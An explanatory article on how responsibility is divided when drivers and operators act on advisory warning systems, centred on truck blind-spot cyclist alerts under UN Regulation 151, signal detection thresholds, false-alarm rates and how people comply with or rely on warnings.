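# Human responsibility when people act on warnings from advisory AI systems

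## What an advisory system does and what is left to the person

An advisory system detects or predicts a hazard and alerts a person, who then decides what to do. Examples include blind-spot lights in trucks and cars, conflict alerts in air traffic control, software that marks a possible tumour on a scan, and alarms in factory control rooms. The person, not the system, has to brake, operate on the patient or close a valve, and when something goes wrong, people naturally ask that person to explain what they did or failed to do. Yet the person may have had only the system's alert, or the lack of one, to go on, and no way to check whether it was right. Who is responsible then depends partly on how the work was divided between person and system, and partly on which meaning of "responsible" is intended.

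### The truck and the cyclist

A truck is approaching a junction, about to turn right. A cyclist on its right is riding in the same direction and means to go straight on, so the truck will cut across the cyclist's path if it turns now. The cyclist is in the driver's blind spot, but a sensor on the truck detects the bicycle, and a small light comes on at the right-hand edge of the driver's view. The system does nothing else, and the driver still controls the truck's speed and direction.

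Regulators first responded to such collisions with side guards and more mirrors, and now require the light as well. According to *Turn assist*, a page from the German automotive industry association VDA, the EU has applied UN Regulation No. 151, which covers these systems, to new models of heavy vehicles and buses since 2022 and to all new registrations since 2024. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 105/00* (2023) reprints the UN text and applies it to new models of wide goods vehicles over 8 tonnes from November 2025 and to all such vehicles from February 2027.

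The regulation requires two signals on heavy trucks. An information signal, always a light, shows that a moving bicycle is nearby and that a turn might endanger it. The light must come on at least 15 metres before the point where the paths would cross, because a truck turning into a narrow street often swings out the other way first, starting about 15 metres back. At 20 km/h the truck covers those 15 metres in 2.7 seconds. For a standing truck, the regulation uses a driver reaction time of 1.4 seconds. If the same figure holds for a moving truck, it travels nearly 8 metres before the driver's foot reaches the brake, which leaves about 7 metres for stopping.

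The collision warning signal comes after the information signal and must differ from it. It may be a light, a sound, a vibration or a combination of these. Turning the steering wheel towards the bicycle or using the indicator can trigger it, but the indicator must not be the only trigger. The driver can switch off the collision warning until the vehicle is next started, but nobody can switch off the information signal by hand. The text is not quite consistent about when the collision warning is due. Its binding part requires the warning when the risk of a collision increases, but its introduction places it "when the collision becomes unavoidable". A driver can still act on a rising risk but can do very little about an unavoidable collision.

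### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to any degree, so they can automate one heavily and leave the next entirely to a person.

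The truck's sensor acquires information by registering a moving object at a certain distance. The system analyses that information by classing the object as a bicycle and working out whether the truck could hit it while turning. Choosing to wait and pressing the brake are left to the driver. In general, an advisory system handles the first two stages, acquiring and analysing information, and a person handles the last two, deciding and acting.

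The division is less tidy than that because the driver can also carry out the first two stages, by looking in the mirrors and judging what they show. The light is a check on the driver's own judgment if the mirrors cover the area it monitors, but otherwise it may be the driver's only source of information about that area.

The other complication is that the analysis already includes some choices. Someone decided in advance how near and how fast a bicycle must be for the light to come on. The regulation settles part of this. It requires no signal for a bicycle more than 30 metres behind the truck's front corner or more than 7 metres ahead of it, or for one more than nine seconds from the crossing point. Whether the driver sees a light therefore depends on decisions other people made, and the driver usually doesn't know what they were.

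### Informing, warning and intervening

Both signals on the truck are warnings in the broad sense of signals from an advisory system that a hazard may be present. The information signal comes early and is off to one side, so a driver looking straight ahead can disregard it but a driver glancing towards the turn will see it. The collision warning signal comes late and is meant to provoke a reaction. Transport Canada's *Blind spot warning* describes a similar pair in ordinary cars. A symbol appears on the side mirror whenever the system detects something in the blind spot, and a beep follows only if the driver switches on the turn signal.

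*Comprehensive Definitions for Automated Driving and ADAS*, by Gasser, Frey and colleagues, sorts driver assistance by how it affects the vehicle's movement. Informing and warning functions affect it only indirectly, because the driver has to act. Intervening functions, such as automatic braking, briefly change the vehicle's movement themselves when an accident is close. In terms of the four stages, an intervention takes over the choice and the action too. Gasser and colleagues place warnings and interventions in the same kind of situation, with the warning usually coming earlier. They observe that by the time a system intervenes in a near-collision, the driver can typically no longer control the situation because human reactions are too slow.

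The same truck could have either a warning system or automatic braking. UNECE's *Blind Spot Information System for the Detection of Bicycles*, a paper for the UN body that oversees vehicle regulations, describes a truck travelling at about 15 km/h that brakes by itself after the turn has begun, once its sensors have detected the bicycle with high confidence. The cyclist's safety then no longer depends entirely on the driver's response.

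A system that only informs and warns keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must decide before anyone or anything takes the action. The phrase is common in policy, but how much human involvement it implies varies widely. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) discuss it for software that ranks job applicants, where European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. On their reading, human oversight requires the recruiter to examine the case and be able to overrule the recommendation, so passively approving the software's ranking is not enough. They fear automation bias, the habit of giving a system's output more weight than it deserves.

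Douer and Meyer (2018) raise the same concern from an engineering perspective in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. A person may be in the loop and still lack a meaningful role, for instance because all the information comes from the machine and the person cannot evaluate any of it independently. The truck driver is in the loop, but whether the driver's role is meaningful depends on what the driver can see and how much time is left.

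### Four things that can happen

At any moment a cyclist is either there or not, and the light is either on or off, which gives four possible events. In each, the driver may follow the system or go against it.

| Event | Cyclist | Light | Driver goes along with the system | Driver goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True warning | Present | On | Waits, and the cyclist passes | Turns across the cyclist's path |
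| False alarm | Absent | On | Waits for nobody | Turns safely |
| Miss | Present | Off | Turns without a further look, across the cyclist's path | Looks anyway, and may see the cyclist |
| Correct silence | Absent | Off | Turns safely | Looks anyway, finds nobody, turns a little later |

Researchers use "compliance" for acting on a warning light when it is on, and "reliance" for not checking for a problem when it is off. The driver sees only whether the light is on, so of the four events in the table, the driver can't tell a true warning from a false alarm, or a miss from a correct silence. The driver has to decide without knowing which event is occurring, although investigators will know afterwards.

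The regulation requires a test for false alarms in which testers drive the truck past a speed-limit sign beside the track while a dummy bicycle stands still. The system fails if the information signal comes on. The Australian version also requires the signal to stay off when the truck passes parked cars or traffic cones. Under the regulation, a separate warning light must come on when dirt or snow on the sensors, or poor light, has put the system out of action, so that the driver can tell "no bicycle detected" from "not working". If the system fails to detect a fault, the driver still cannot tell the difference.

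Whether a signal counts as true depends on what it means. If the information light comes on for a cyclist who really is there, and the driver goes straight ahead, no collision was coming. The signal was probably still not a false alarm, since it means only that a nearby bicycle might be in danger if the truck turned. The collision warning signal means something stronger, and a driver who heard it while driving straight past the same cyclist could fairly call it false. The drafters ran into this difficulty too. When the information signal is due, the system cannot yet detect how tightly the truck will turn, so the same positions of truck and bicycle might require a signal in one test and forbid it in another. In the extra tests that raise this problem, the drafters gave up checking whether the signal came too early, and they count the traffic-sign test as enough.

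The four events can also have very unequal consequences. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli cheese factory in which an alert shows that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The tank's sensor sometimes short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. For physical reasons it cannot make the opposite mistake, so the factory has false alarms but no misses. An operator who follows a false alert pumps detergent into good milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. If the operator doubts a true alert and leaves the control room to climb up and look inside the tank, the check delays production by 15 minutes, which costs about 750 shekels. For the truck driver, dismissing a true warning is the worse mistake because it can kill someone, while following a false alarm takes a few seconds.

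### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety in the sense that it was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship in the sense that he caused it, though he always held the winter storms responsible in that same sense. The courts found him responsible for negligence, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. All these meanings apply to the captain, which is why ordinary speech can use one word for them. With an advisory system, they may apply to different parties.

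*Role responsibility* is the set of duties that come with a position. The truck driver's duties include looking before turning, and the light does not remove them. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes a driver whose car provides only warnings or emergency interventions as "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". A driver who neglects the role still holds it. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on but is still the driver.

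*Causal responsibility* concerns what a person contributed to the result, and writers use the term in two ways. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a threshold that an actor meets by being a cause at all, however minor. The paper suggests testing whether the actor's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring the result about. A driver who turns into a cyclist passes this test, because without the turn the other conditions would not have produced the collision. Douer and Meyer treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree, meaning how much the person's own contribution determined what happened, and have developed a formula for it. This second sense is the relevant one when people ask how much of a decision was the driver's. A driver who could see nothing and simply did what the light indicated may have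 contributed very little.

*Moral responsibility* means being properly open to blame or praise. According to Porter and colleagues, it requires causation, control (the person could have done otherwise) and knowledge (the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences). *Liability* means being legally bound to pay compensation or undergo punishment. It also requires a causal link, along with a legal duty, though the law can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong.

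*Accountability* is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. It comes before blame and may never lead to it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a man who has driven into someone's parked car. The owner can demand an explanation at once, but should not blame him yet. If the man can explain that he swerved to avoid a small boy, he has answered for the damage and escapes blame. He would also have answered for it by explaining that he swerved to avoid a snail, but the owner may well find that reason inadequate. Duff calls this answerability. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for a later stage, deserving resentment or a demand for an apology, which is already a form of blame.

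Suppose the truck's warning system misses the cyclist. The driver checks the mirrors, sees nobody and no warning light, turns slowly and hits the bicycle. The driver had the duty to look before turning throughout, and the turn was one cause of the collision. It is much less clear how far the driver's own judgement determined the result, because the mirrors and the system both wrongly indicated that the way was clear. The driver must give an account of what happened. Moral responsibility will depend on whether the driver could reasonably have known more, and liability on what the law requires of a driver in that situation.

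If the light had been on and the driver, running late, had turned anyway, the duty and the injury would be the same, but far more of the outcome would be due to the driver's own choice. A driver who stops using the mirrors and trusts the light for years neglects the duty every day, but causes no harm if they never hit anyone.

Douer and Meyer give three reasons why a person's duty may exceed their influence. First, the person may lack the authority to do what the role demands, as when a haulage firm sends a driver out with a broken sensor and refuses to delay the trip. Second, the machine may be so opaque that the person cannot use the authority they have. Third, the person may be free to overrule the system at any time but still hardly affect the results, because of the probabilities involved. For example, a driver who cannot see into the blind spot and has a sensor that is nearly always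 right is free to ignore the sensor but has little reason to do so.

In all three situations, the law may still hold the person fully responsible. A rule that leaves the final decision to a person establishes who has the duty. Does it also make that person responsible for what follows, in the senses that justify blame or punishment, and if so, under what conditions?

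## When a system warns and how often the warning is right

A driver who turns while the cyclist warning light is on goes against a warning. That mistake is more serious the more often such warnings are right, and a driver who has seen hundreds of them will have a rough idea of how often that is. The rate depends on the threshold the system's makers have set for a warning and, just as much, on how often a cyclist really is in danger, which the makers cannot control.

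### When the light has to come on

UN Regulation 151 applies while the truck is standing or moving forward at up to 30 km/h, in light brighter than 15 lux, roughly the level of a well-lit street at night. The system has to respond to a bicycle moving at 5 to 20 km/h, 0.9 to 4.25 metres from the side of the truck, if a typical turn by the driver would cause a collision within 6 metres of the truck's front corner. At gaps below 0.9 metres, the system only has to respond to a bicycle level with the front wheel.

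These ranges come from crash data. *"Blind spot" accidents*, a summary by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), reports that trucks in such crashes travel at up to 30 km/h and bicycles at up to 20 km/h, and that the two start side by side, 1.5 to 4.5 metres apart. The regulation's tests use gaps of 1.25 and 4.25 metres. These are probably the same distances measured to the edge of the bicycle, which the regulation places 25 centimetres from its centreline.

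The latest moment for the light is the "last point of information". An annex in the text that Australia's Department of Infrastructure reprints defines it as 15 metres before the collision point or the truck's stopping distance, whichever is longer. To the 1.4-second reaction time it adds braking at 5 metres per second squared. With the speed v in metres per second, this gives:

stopping distance = 1.4 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 5)

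At 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second), the truck travels 7.8 metres while the driver reacts and another 3.1 while braking, so the 15-metre rule leaves about 4 metres to spare. From 26 km/h upwards, the stopping distance exceeds 15 metres and replaces 15 metres as the limit. At 30 km/h it is 18.6 metres, which leaves no margin, so a driver who needs two seconds to react stops 5 metres too late. However, few drivers take a sharp right turn at that speed, and most will already be slowing down.

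The light must not come on too early either. The "first point of information" is about four seconds of driving before the last one, adjusted for where along the truck's side the bicycle would hit. In the regulation's first test case, the truck moves at 10 km/h and the bicycle at 20 km/h, and the light must come on between 26.1 and 15 metres before the collision point.

The calculation is simpler for a standing truck, because the driver only has to stay put. The light must be on by the time a cyclist coming up from behind at 20 km/h is 7.77 metres short of the truck's front, which is about how far the bicycle travels in 1.4 seconds. For a cyclist crossing in front of the truck at 5 km/h, the limit is 2 metres.

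The regulation gives no such distances for the collision warning signal. The manufacturer decides what counts as a potential collision and explains the strategy to the testers, who check that the system follows it. The regulation does not require a collision warning for trucks of up to 8 tonnes or for small buses.

### Why the early signal is a quiet one

The regulation's introduction gives two reasons for not relying on the collision warning alone. A strong warning is justified only when a crash is likely, because drivers otherwise tend to ignore it. But once a crash is likely, there are many situations in which "the accident cannot be avoided despite the warning".

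Suppose a truck is turning at 20 km/h and the collision warning sounds 8 metres before the cyclist's path. The truck travels 7.8 metres while the driver reacts, so it reaches the cyclist's path at almost full speed. A warning at 15 metres would have left room to stop, but the driver may not have begun to turn by then, and the system cannot predict whether there will be a conflict.

The drafters' solution was a light weak enough to come on early without annoying anyone, but a light that weak is also easy to overlook. They recommend placing it about 40 degrees to the right of straight ahead, and the binding text requires at least 30 degrees in most trucks. In the introduction, they only assume that such a design is possible, and they cite no experiment.

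BASt returned to this problem in a UNECE paper dated 8 May 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists among the documents for a UN meeting that month. BASt repeats that a low-intensity signal annoys drivers little, so they have little reason to switch it off, while a high-intensity warning risks annoying them and being switched off. It concludes that automatic braking should be the next step against blind-spot crashes and suggests that the UN working party discuss Regulation 151 again.

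GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R151* (2022) describes an amendment that regulators adopted partly to make automatic braking easier to introduce. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) says that Germany proposed work on braking for blind-spot cases in September 2025 and that several delegations liked the proposal. Canada and Denmark discussed whether pedestrian detection on trucks was mature enough. VDA reports that its members are developing a system that brakes for cyclists and pedestrians.

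Automatic braking eliminates the delay while the driver reacts, but the system can still be wrong. A false alarm then stops a truck in traffic, which is worse than an unnecessary warning light.

### In front of the truck, and out of the system's reach

A separate rule, *UN Regulation No. 159* (2021), covers people directly in front of the cab, where a driver sitting high up may not see them. It applies when a truck or bus is about to move off or is driving straight ahead at less than 10 km/h. The system watches a zone that starts 0.8 metres ahead of the vehicle and ends either at 3.7 metres or at the edge of the blind spot, whichever the manufacturer chooses. It must respond to pedestrians and cyclists who cross at 3 to 5 km/h, and to cyclists ahead who are standing still or riding slowly in the same direction.

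This regulation also has two signals, an early light and a collision warning, which must combine at least two of light, sound and vibration. Unlike the bicycle rule, the 2021 text says manufacturers can provide an off switch for the whole system. Drivers must turn it off with a deliberate action, such as holding a button down, and it comes back on at the next start. The drafters add that false warnings should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off.

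Both rules leave gaps. Regulation 151 does not require the system to respond to pedestrians beside the truck, stationary bicycles, or bicycles outside the speed, distance and light ranges it specifies. Manufacturers may also design the system to switch itself off in certain situations, such as when a snowplough is attached or the crew is emptying waste containers, as long as a constant light shows the driver that it is off.

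Tests have revealed other gaps. TCS's *Lkw-Abbiegeassistenten retten Leben* (2021) reports a comparison of nine systems for existing trucks by the Swiss motoring club, the Swiss accident-prevention body BFU and the German motoring club ADAC. None of the nine detected a cyclist on the far side of a row of parked vehicles. Some failed to respond to a cyclist riding parallel to the truck at a distance of 2.75 metres or more. Three responded only when the cyclist was overtaking the truck, not when the two moved side by side or the truck was overtaking. But all nine also recognised pedestrians and e-scooter riders, which Regulation 151 doesn't require.

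Car makers publish lists of conditions in which their warning systems may fail. Kia's *Limitations of Blind-Spot Collision-Avoidance Assist* states that the function may fail or act unexpectedly in heavy rain, on wet roads, on curves and slopes, near guardrails and signs, and for three seconds after the car starts. The list also includes bicycles, pedestrians, buses and low sports cars. A driver who took account of the whole list would have to check the mirrors on nearly every trip, and the manual tells drivers to pay attention at all times.

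### Choosing the threshold

No sensor separates dangerous from harmless situations perfectly, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough for a warning. The standard tool for thinking about this decision is signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for radar in the Second World War. Scurich (2022) recounts this history and proposes using the theory in aviation security.

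Suppose the system reduces its sensor data to one number, the strength of the evidence that a turn would hit a cyclist. The number is usually high when a cyclist is on a collision course and low when the cycle lane is empty. But it may be fairly high for a metal signpost, or fairly low for a cyclist half hidden by a hedge. If we graph how often each number occurs, with one curve for turns that would hit a cyclist and another for turns that would not, the two curves overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, both are normal curves of the same width.

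The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the system's sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"). At a d′ of zero the curves coincide and the system is guessing. At 3 they hardly overlap. Researchers can work it out from two proportions that they can observe:

d′ = z(share of hazards detected) − z(share of harmless situations that set off a false alarm)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations. A system that detects 95% of hazards and gives false alarms in 5% of harmless situations has a d′ of 1.64 − (−1.64), or about 3.3. The same calculation works for a driver looking in the mirrors, because the driver also judges from imperfect evidence whether anyone is there.

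The threshold is the number above which the system warns. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both requires better sensors or software, such as a camera that can tell a cyclist from a signpost.

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the base rate, the share of turns in which there really is a conflict. A given sensor reading is more likely with a conflict than without by some factor, the likelihood ratio. Multiplying this by the prior odds, p ÷ (1 − p), gives the odds of a conflict once the reading is in. Warning is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The system should therefore warn whenever the likelihood ratio is greater than

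β = (1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

This version assumes that true warnings and correct silences cause no loss. The threshold, measured on the evidence scale from the peak of the harmless curve, is then d′ ÷ 2 + ln(β) ÷ d′. It is higher when hazards are rare, because most high readings then come from harmless situations. It is lower when misses do more harm.

An engineer can measure d′ and estimate p, but no measurement can determine how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one injury to a cyclist. Scurich calls the choice of an acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment". For the truck, a manufacturer or regulator has made that judgement before the driver sees the warning light.

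### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Truck drivers make 10,000 right turns, and 1 in 500 involves a real conflict with a cyclist. That makes 20 conflicts and 9,980 harmless turns. With a loose threshold, the system detects 95% of the conflicts and gives a false alarm on 5% of the harmless turns. With a strict threshold, it detects 80% of the conflicts and gives a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless turns.

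| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 19 | 16 |
| Misses | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 499 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 19 of 518, or 3.7% | 16 of 66, or 24% |
| Conflicts among turns without a warning | 1 in 9,482 | about 1 in 2,480 |

With the loose threshold, the system correctly classifies 95% of conflicts and 95% of harmless turns, yet more than 96% of its warnings are false. Harmless turns outnumber conflicts 499 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces far more false warnings than true ones. For half the warnings to be true, the system could raise only 19 false alarms for the 19 conflicts it detects, which is an error rate of 0.19% on harmless turns.

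A driver who makes 50 right turns a day would make 10,000 in 200 working days. With the loose threshold, that driver would get two or three false alarms a day and a true warning about once every ten days. With the strict threshold, the driver would get a false alarm about every four days and a true warning every twelve or thirteen.

The strict threshold saves 449 false alarms and misses three more conflicts, so each extra conflict detected under the loose threshold costs about 150 false alarms. If a miss is more than 150 times as bad as a false alarm, the loose setting is the better of the two. The formula for β gives a similar picture. The loose setting is ideal when a miss is 499 times as bad as a false alarm, and the strict one when it is roughly 25 times as bad. (The strict figures belong to a slightly better detector, with a d′ of 3.4 instead of 3.3. The original detector would find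 only 76% of conflicts at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.)

Comparing a few seconds' wait with a possible death may overstate the case for the loose setting, because not every conflict ends in a collision and the 499th false alarm may do more harm than the first. If drivers get used to false alarms and stop heeding the light, they will ignore some of the 19 true warnings too.

By 1997, developers had built collision alarms for cars with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed analytically that the probability of a collision, given an alarm, could still be quite low because collisions are so rare.

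The base rate also depends on what the signal means. Suppose a moving bicycle is near the truck on 1 turn in 10, which is again an invented number. If the light means only "there is a bicycle nearby", the same system with the same error rates gives 950 true signals and 450 false ones, so 68% are true. A further advantage of the early information signal is therefore that it is true far more often than the collision warning, but the driver learns less from it because most nearby bicycles are in no danger.

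### What researchers and testers have measured

Recent research systems have error rates close to those in the example. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) describes a system that predicts the paths of surrounding vehicles and adjusts its threshold to the traffic. On its test set, it missed 6.8% of the dangerous situations and gave false alarms in 8.2% of the harmless ones. Together, these error rates and the system's overall score imply that about 89% of its warnings were true and that about two in five of the test situations were dangerous. If only 1 in 500 situations were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the warnings would be true.

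*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a much stricter setting in a simulation of a last-resort brake for automated vehicles. The designers wanted few needless emergency stops and expected the vehicle's main driving system to deal with most crossing traffic first. In crossing situations, the brake came on in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.1%) but failed to come on in 24% of the collisions it could have avoided. About 97% of the brake commands were justified, again because collisions were common in the simulation. If only 1 in 500 crossing situations led to a collision, about 12% of the commands would be justified.

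In a second set of simulations from the same work, with a vehicle braking ahead, the system missed just 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. Only 18 trials were harmless, and the brake came on in 4 of them. That is a false-alarm rate of 22%, but 18 trials are too few for a reliable estimate.

Numbers from real roads are scarcer. *Lkw-Abbiegeassistenten im Vergleich*, a comparison sheet from the Austrian motoring club ÖAMTC, apparently from 2019, covers four turn assistants for trucks. The testers drove about 38 kilometres through five kinds of junction and recorded how often traffic signs and traffic lights set off each system. The rates were 0% for a radar system, 6% and 22% for two camera systems, and 59% for an ultrasonic one. In April 2019, Auto-Medienportal's *Lkw-Abbiegeassistenten schneiden gut ab* reported on an ADAC test of at least three of the same systems. That test also found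 few false alarms from the systems that could distinguish cyclists from signs and trees.

The TCS comparison two years later supports the same conclusion, though it gives no percentages. Its best system produced no false warnings in real traffic and still detected cyclists 6 metres away. Systems that could not classify what they detected produced many false warnings. In signal detection terms, the better systems had a higher d′, so their makers could reduce false alarms without accepting more misses.

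The tests covered add-on equipment from several years ago, so these figures don't measure how often the factory-fitted systems on new trucks are wrong today. In a more recent and broader survey, reported in VOL.AT's *ÖAMTC Analysis*, 65% of 190 frequent drivers said they had experienced malfunctions in driver assistance systems. This shows that the experience is common, but a driver who has had one malfunction in five years counts the same as one who has them daily.

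A percentage can be hard to interpret if it is unclear what it is a percentage of. The ÖAMTC sheet does not say whether 59% is the share of signs and lights that set off the ultrasonic system or the share of its warnings that were false. In the worked example, the 499 false alarms are 5% of the harmless turns and 96% of the warnings, and a report could call either figure "the false-alarm rate".

The false-alarm rate also depends on the length of the period that researchers count as one situation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested an alarm that predicts when drivers will take back control from a car's automation. At one setting, its false-alarm rate was 5.3% when the researchers counted short intervals and 10.0% when they counted longer windows made up of several intervals. A longer window gives the alarm more chances to go off.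 The researchers point out that neither figure is a rate per hour of driving, which is probably closer to what a driver notices.

### Was it a false alarm if nothing happened?

All these calculations assume that someone can sort the warnings into true and false. That is easy for a collision with no warning, or a warning on an empty road. It is much harder when the warning sounds, the driver brakes and the truck stops a metre short of the cyclist, because nobody observes what would have happened without the warning. The warning may have prevented a collision, but the driver may have been about to brake anyway, or the cyclist may have been about to stop.

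If evaluators count a warning as true only when a crash follows, a perfect system with drivers who always obeyed it would have no true warnings. If they count every close pass as a hazard, the result depends on how they define "close". Suppose that in 100 of the 499 false alarms in the worked example, a cyclist passed within two metres of the truck. Counting those warnings as true raises the share of true warnings from 4% to 23%, with no change to the system. Close passes without a warning would then also have to count as misses, so the detection rate might fall.

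Sapundzhi (2026) tested a low-cost prototype warning system on 2,844 video sequences derived from dashcam footage by the company Nexar. Automatic scoring gave a false-alarm rate of 76% to 83%, but Sapundzhi calls this figure unreliable because most of the clips show near misses, and the scoring counted correct warnings about near misses as false alarms. A person reviewed a separate set of scenarios and found that the prototype gave timely warnings in 47 of 50 events involving traffic ahead.

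*BADAS* (2025), which builds on a collision-prediction challenge by the same company, counts near misses as hazards if the driver had to take evasive action. A warning before an emergency swerve therefore counts as a success. This seems closer to what a driver wants from a warning, but it makes the hazard label depend partly on how the driver reacts. A nervous driver's needless swerve may be labeled a hazard. The method may also miss a real hazard if a distracted driver passes a cyclist by luck without reacting.

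Another option is to let an event belong to the category "hazard" to a degree between 0 and 1, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) do in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. If a close pass rates 0.7 and the system gives a full warning, the event counts as 0.7 of a correct detection and 0.3 of a false alarm. Adding up these fractions gives detection and false-alarm rates as before. This method avoids discarding or misclassifying near misses, but someone still has to decide how to rate each one.

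### What a type-approval test can show

Before a manufacturer can sell a truck with one of these systems, testers have to approve the type. For Regulation 151, they drive the truck along a marked corridor on a flat, dry track while a dummy bicycle moves beside it, using seven standard combinations of speed and distance. The truck doesn't turn, and the driver leaves the indicator off. The light has to come on in time in every case, and each run includes the false-alarm check with the speed-limit sign.

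This shows that the system can detect a bicycle in seven situations and can ignore a signpost. It cannot show how often warnings will be right in traffic, because the testers put a bicycle in every run and so set the base rate themselves. Seven runs are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the signs were a random sample of all those a truck will pass, seven runs without a false alarm would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 35%.

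Results on the track and on the road can differ widely. The ÖAMTC comparison included a similar track test, in which the truck drove at 10 km/h past a sign in a corridor of cones. All four systems passed, including the one that had the 59% rate of false triggers on the road.

Seiniger, who works at BASt, writes in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches* that a mechanical part that passes a test under the worst conditions will usually pass under milder ones too. Software may not, and a manufacturer can tune it to a few known tests, as the car emissions scandal of 2015 showed. Seiniger favours rules that set requirements for the whole operating range and let testers choose their own cases. Authorities in other countries can then retest vehicles that are already approved.

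Regulation 151 now lets manufacturers choose between the old test and an alternative that Seiniger describes. In the alternative, a person drives the truck through realistic turns while instruments record its path. A robot then repeats each turn exactly, with a dummy bicycle on a collision course, and testers check whether the light came on early enough for the truck to stop. Seiniger argues that this makes it impossible to tune a system to a few test cases, but that seems too strong, because manufacturers can still choose the old test. The Australian version of the regulation also omits the clause that lets testers add their own cases to the standard seven.

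The new test checks only whether the light comes on in time. To test for false alarms, the regulation still uses the original corridor and signpost. It also requires manufacturers to minimise false warnings from cones, signs, hedges and parked cars, but it sets no maximum rate, so a manufacturer can obtain approval without measuring how often the light is wrong on the road.

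## How people respond to warnings and to silence

Truck drivers learn how much to trust the cyclist warning light mostly by driving with it. Sometimes it comes on and they see a cyclist, sometimes it comes on and they see nobody, and on most turns it stays off and nothing happens. From this they form one habit for when the light is on and another for when it is off.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished complying with a warning from relying on its absence, and argued that the two should depend on different facts about the system. Meyer later developed the formula for causal responsibility with Douer.

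Compliance with warnings should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are true, while reliance on silence should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silences during which there is no hazard. If a system gives many false alarms but never misses a cyclist, the driver has less reason to brake when the warning light comes on but can trust its silence completely. If it never gives a false alarm but misses every third cyclist, the driver should brake whenever the light is on and look in the mirrors whenever it is off.

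People do not respond to warnings and to silence entirely independently. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), showed 60 students blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and asked whether the grid contained a 3, as half of them did. In some blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") appeared just before each grid. For two groups, the red cue was right 90% of the time and the green cue either 75% or 95%. For the other two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time and the red cue either 75% or 95%. The researchers measured how far each cue shifted a student's threshold for reporting a 3, compared with blocks without cues.

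Students complied with the red cue about equally, however reliable the green one was. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, they made no measurable use of the green cue, even though it was right 90% of the time. Earlier experiments, which Wiczorek and colleagues summarise, had found the same pattern, with misses reducing only reliance and false alarms reducing both reliance and compliance. The simple rule that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance is therefore correct but incomplete, because false alarms also reduce reliance.

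One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Drivers know when they have stopped for nobody, but if they turn without looking, they may never learn that the system missed someone. That cannot be the full explanation, because the students saw after every grid whether they had been right. Perhaps people fear misses more than false alarms, so they go back to checking for themselves at any sign of unreliability. If truck drivers react the same way, an annoying light would at least make them look more. But each group had only about 15 students, and unlike truck drivers in traffic, they had nothing to do except look at the grids, where a "threat" was present half the time.

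### After many false alarms

Alarm fatigue is when people have had so many false alarms that they respond to new ones late or not at all. This isn't necessarily foolish. With the loose threshold in the worked example, only about one warning in 27 was real, so a driver who ignored one would nearly always come to no harm. But the driver can't tell from the light which warnings are real.

Some false alarms do less harm than others. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (2007), Lees and Lee used a driving simulator to compare random alarms, which went off for no reason the driver could find, with unnecessary alarms, which went off in situations that the system classed as hazardous but the driver did not. Random alarms reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms increased both in later events, apparently because drivers could see what had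 triggered them.

If a collision warning sounds for a cyclist who is riding safely past, the driver learns that the sensor works, but if it sounds for a signpost the driver hasn't noticed, the driver learns that it doesn't. Both are false alarms by the usual definition, so two systems with the same false-alarm rate could leave drivers with very different habits. A system that can distinguish cyclists from signposts has an advantage even if it warns just as often.

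People can also comply too much. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* describes an experiment in which students used a warning indicator to help them detect a visual signal. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones until the end. They found worthless warnings especially hard to ignore when the indicator was part of the display they were judging. A warning symbol on a car's side mirror may be hard to ignore for the same reason.

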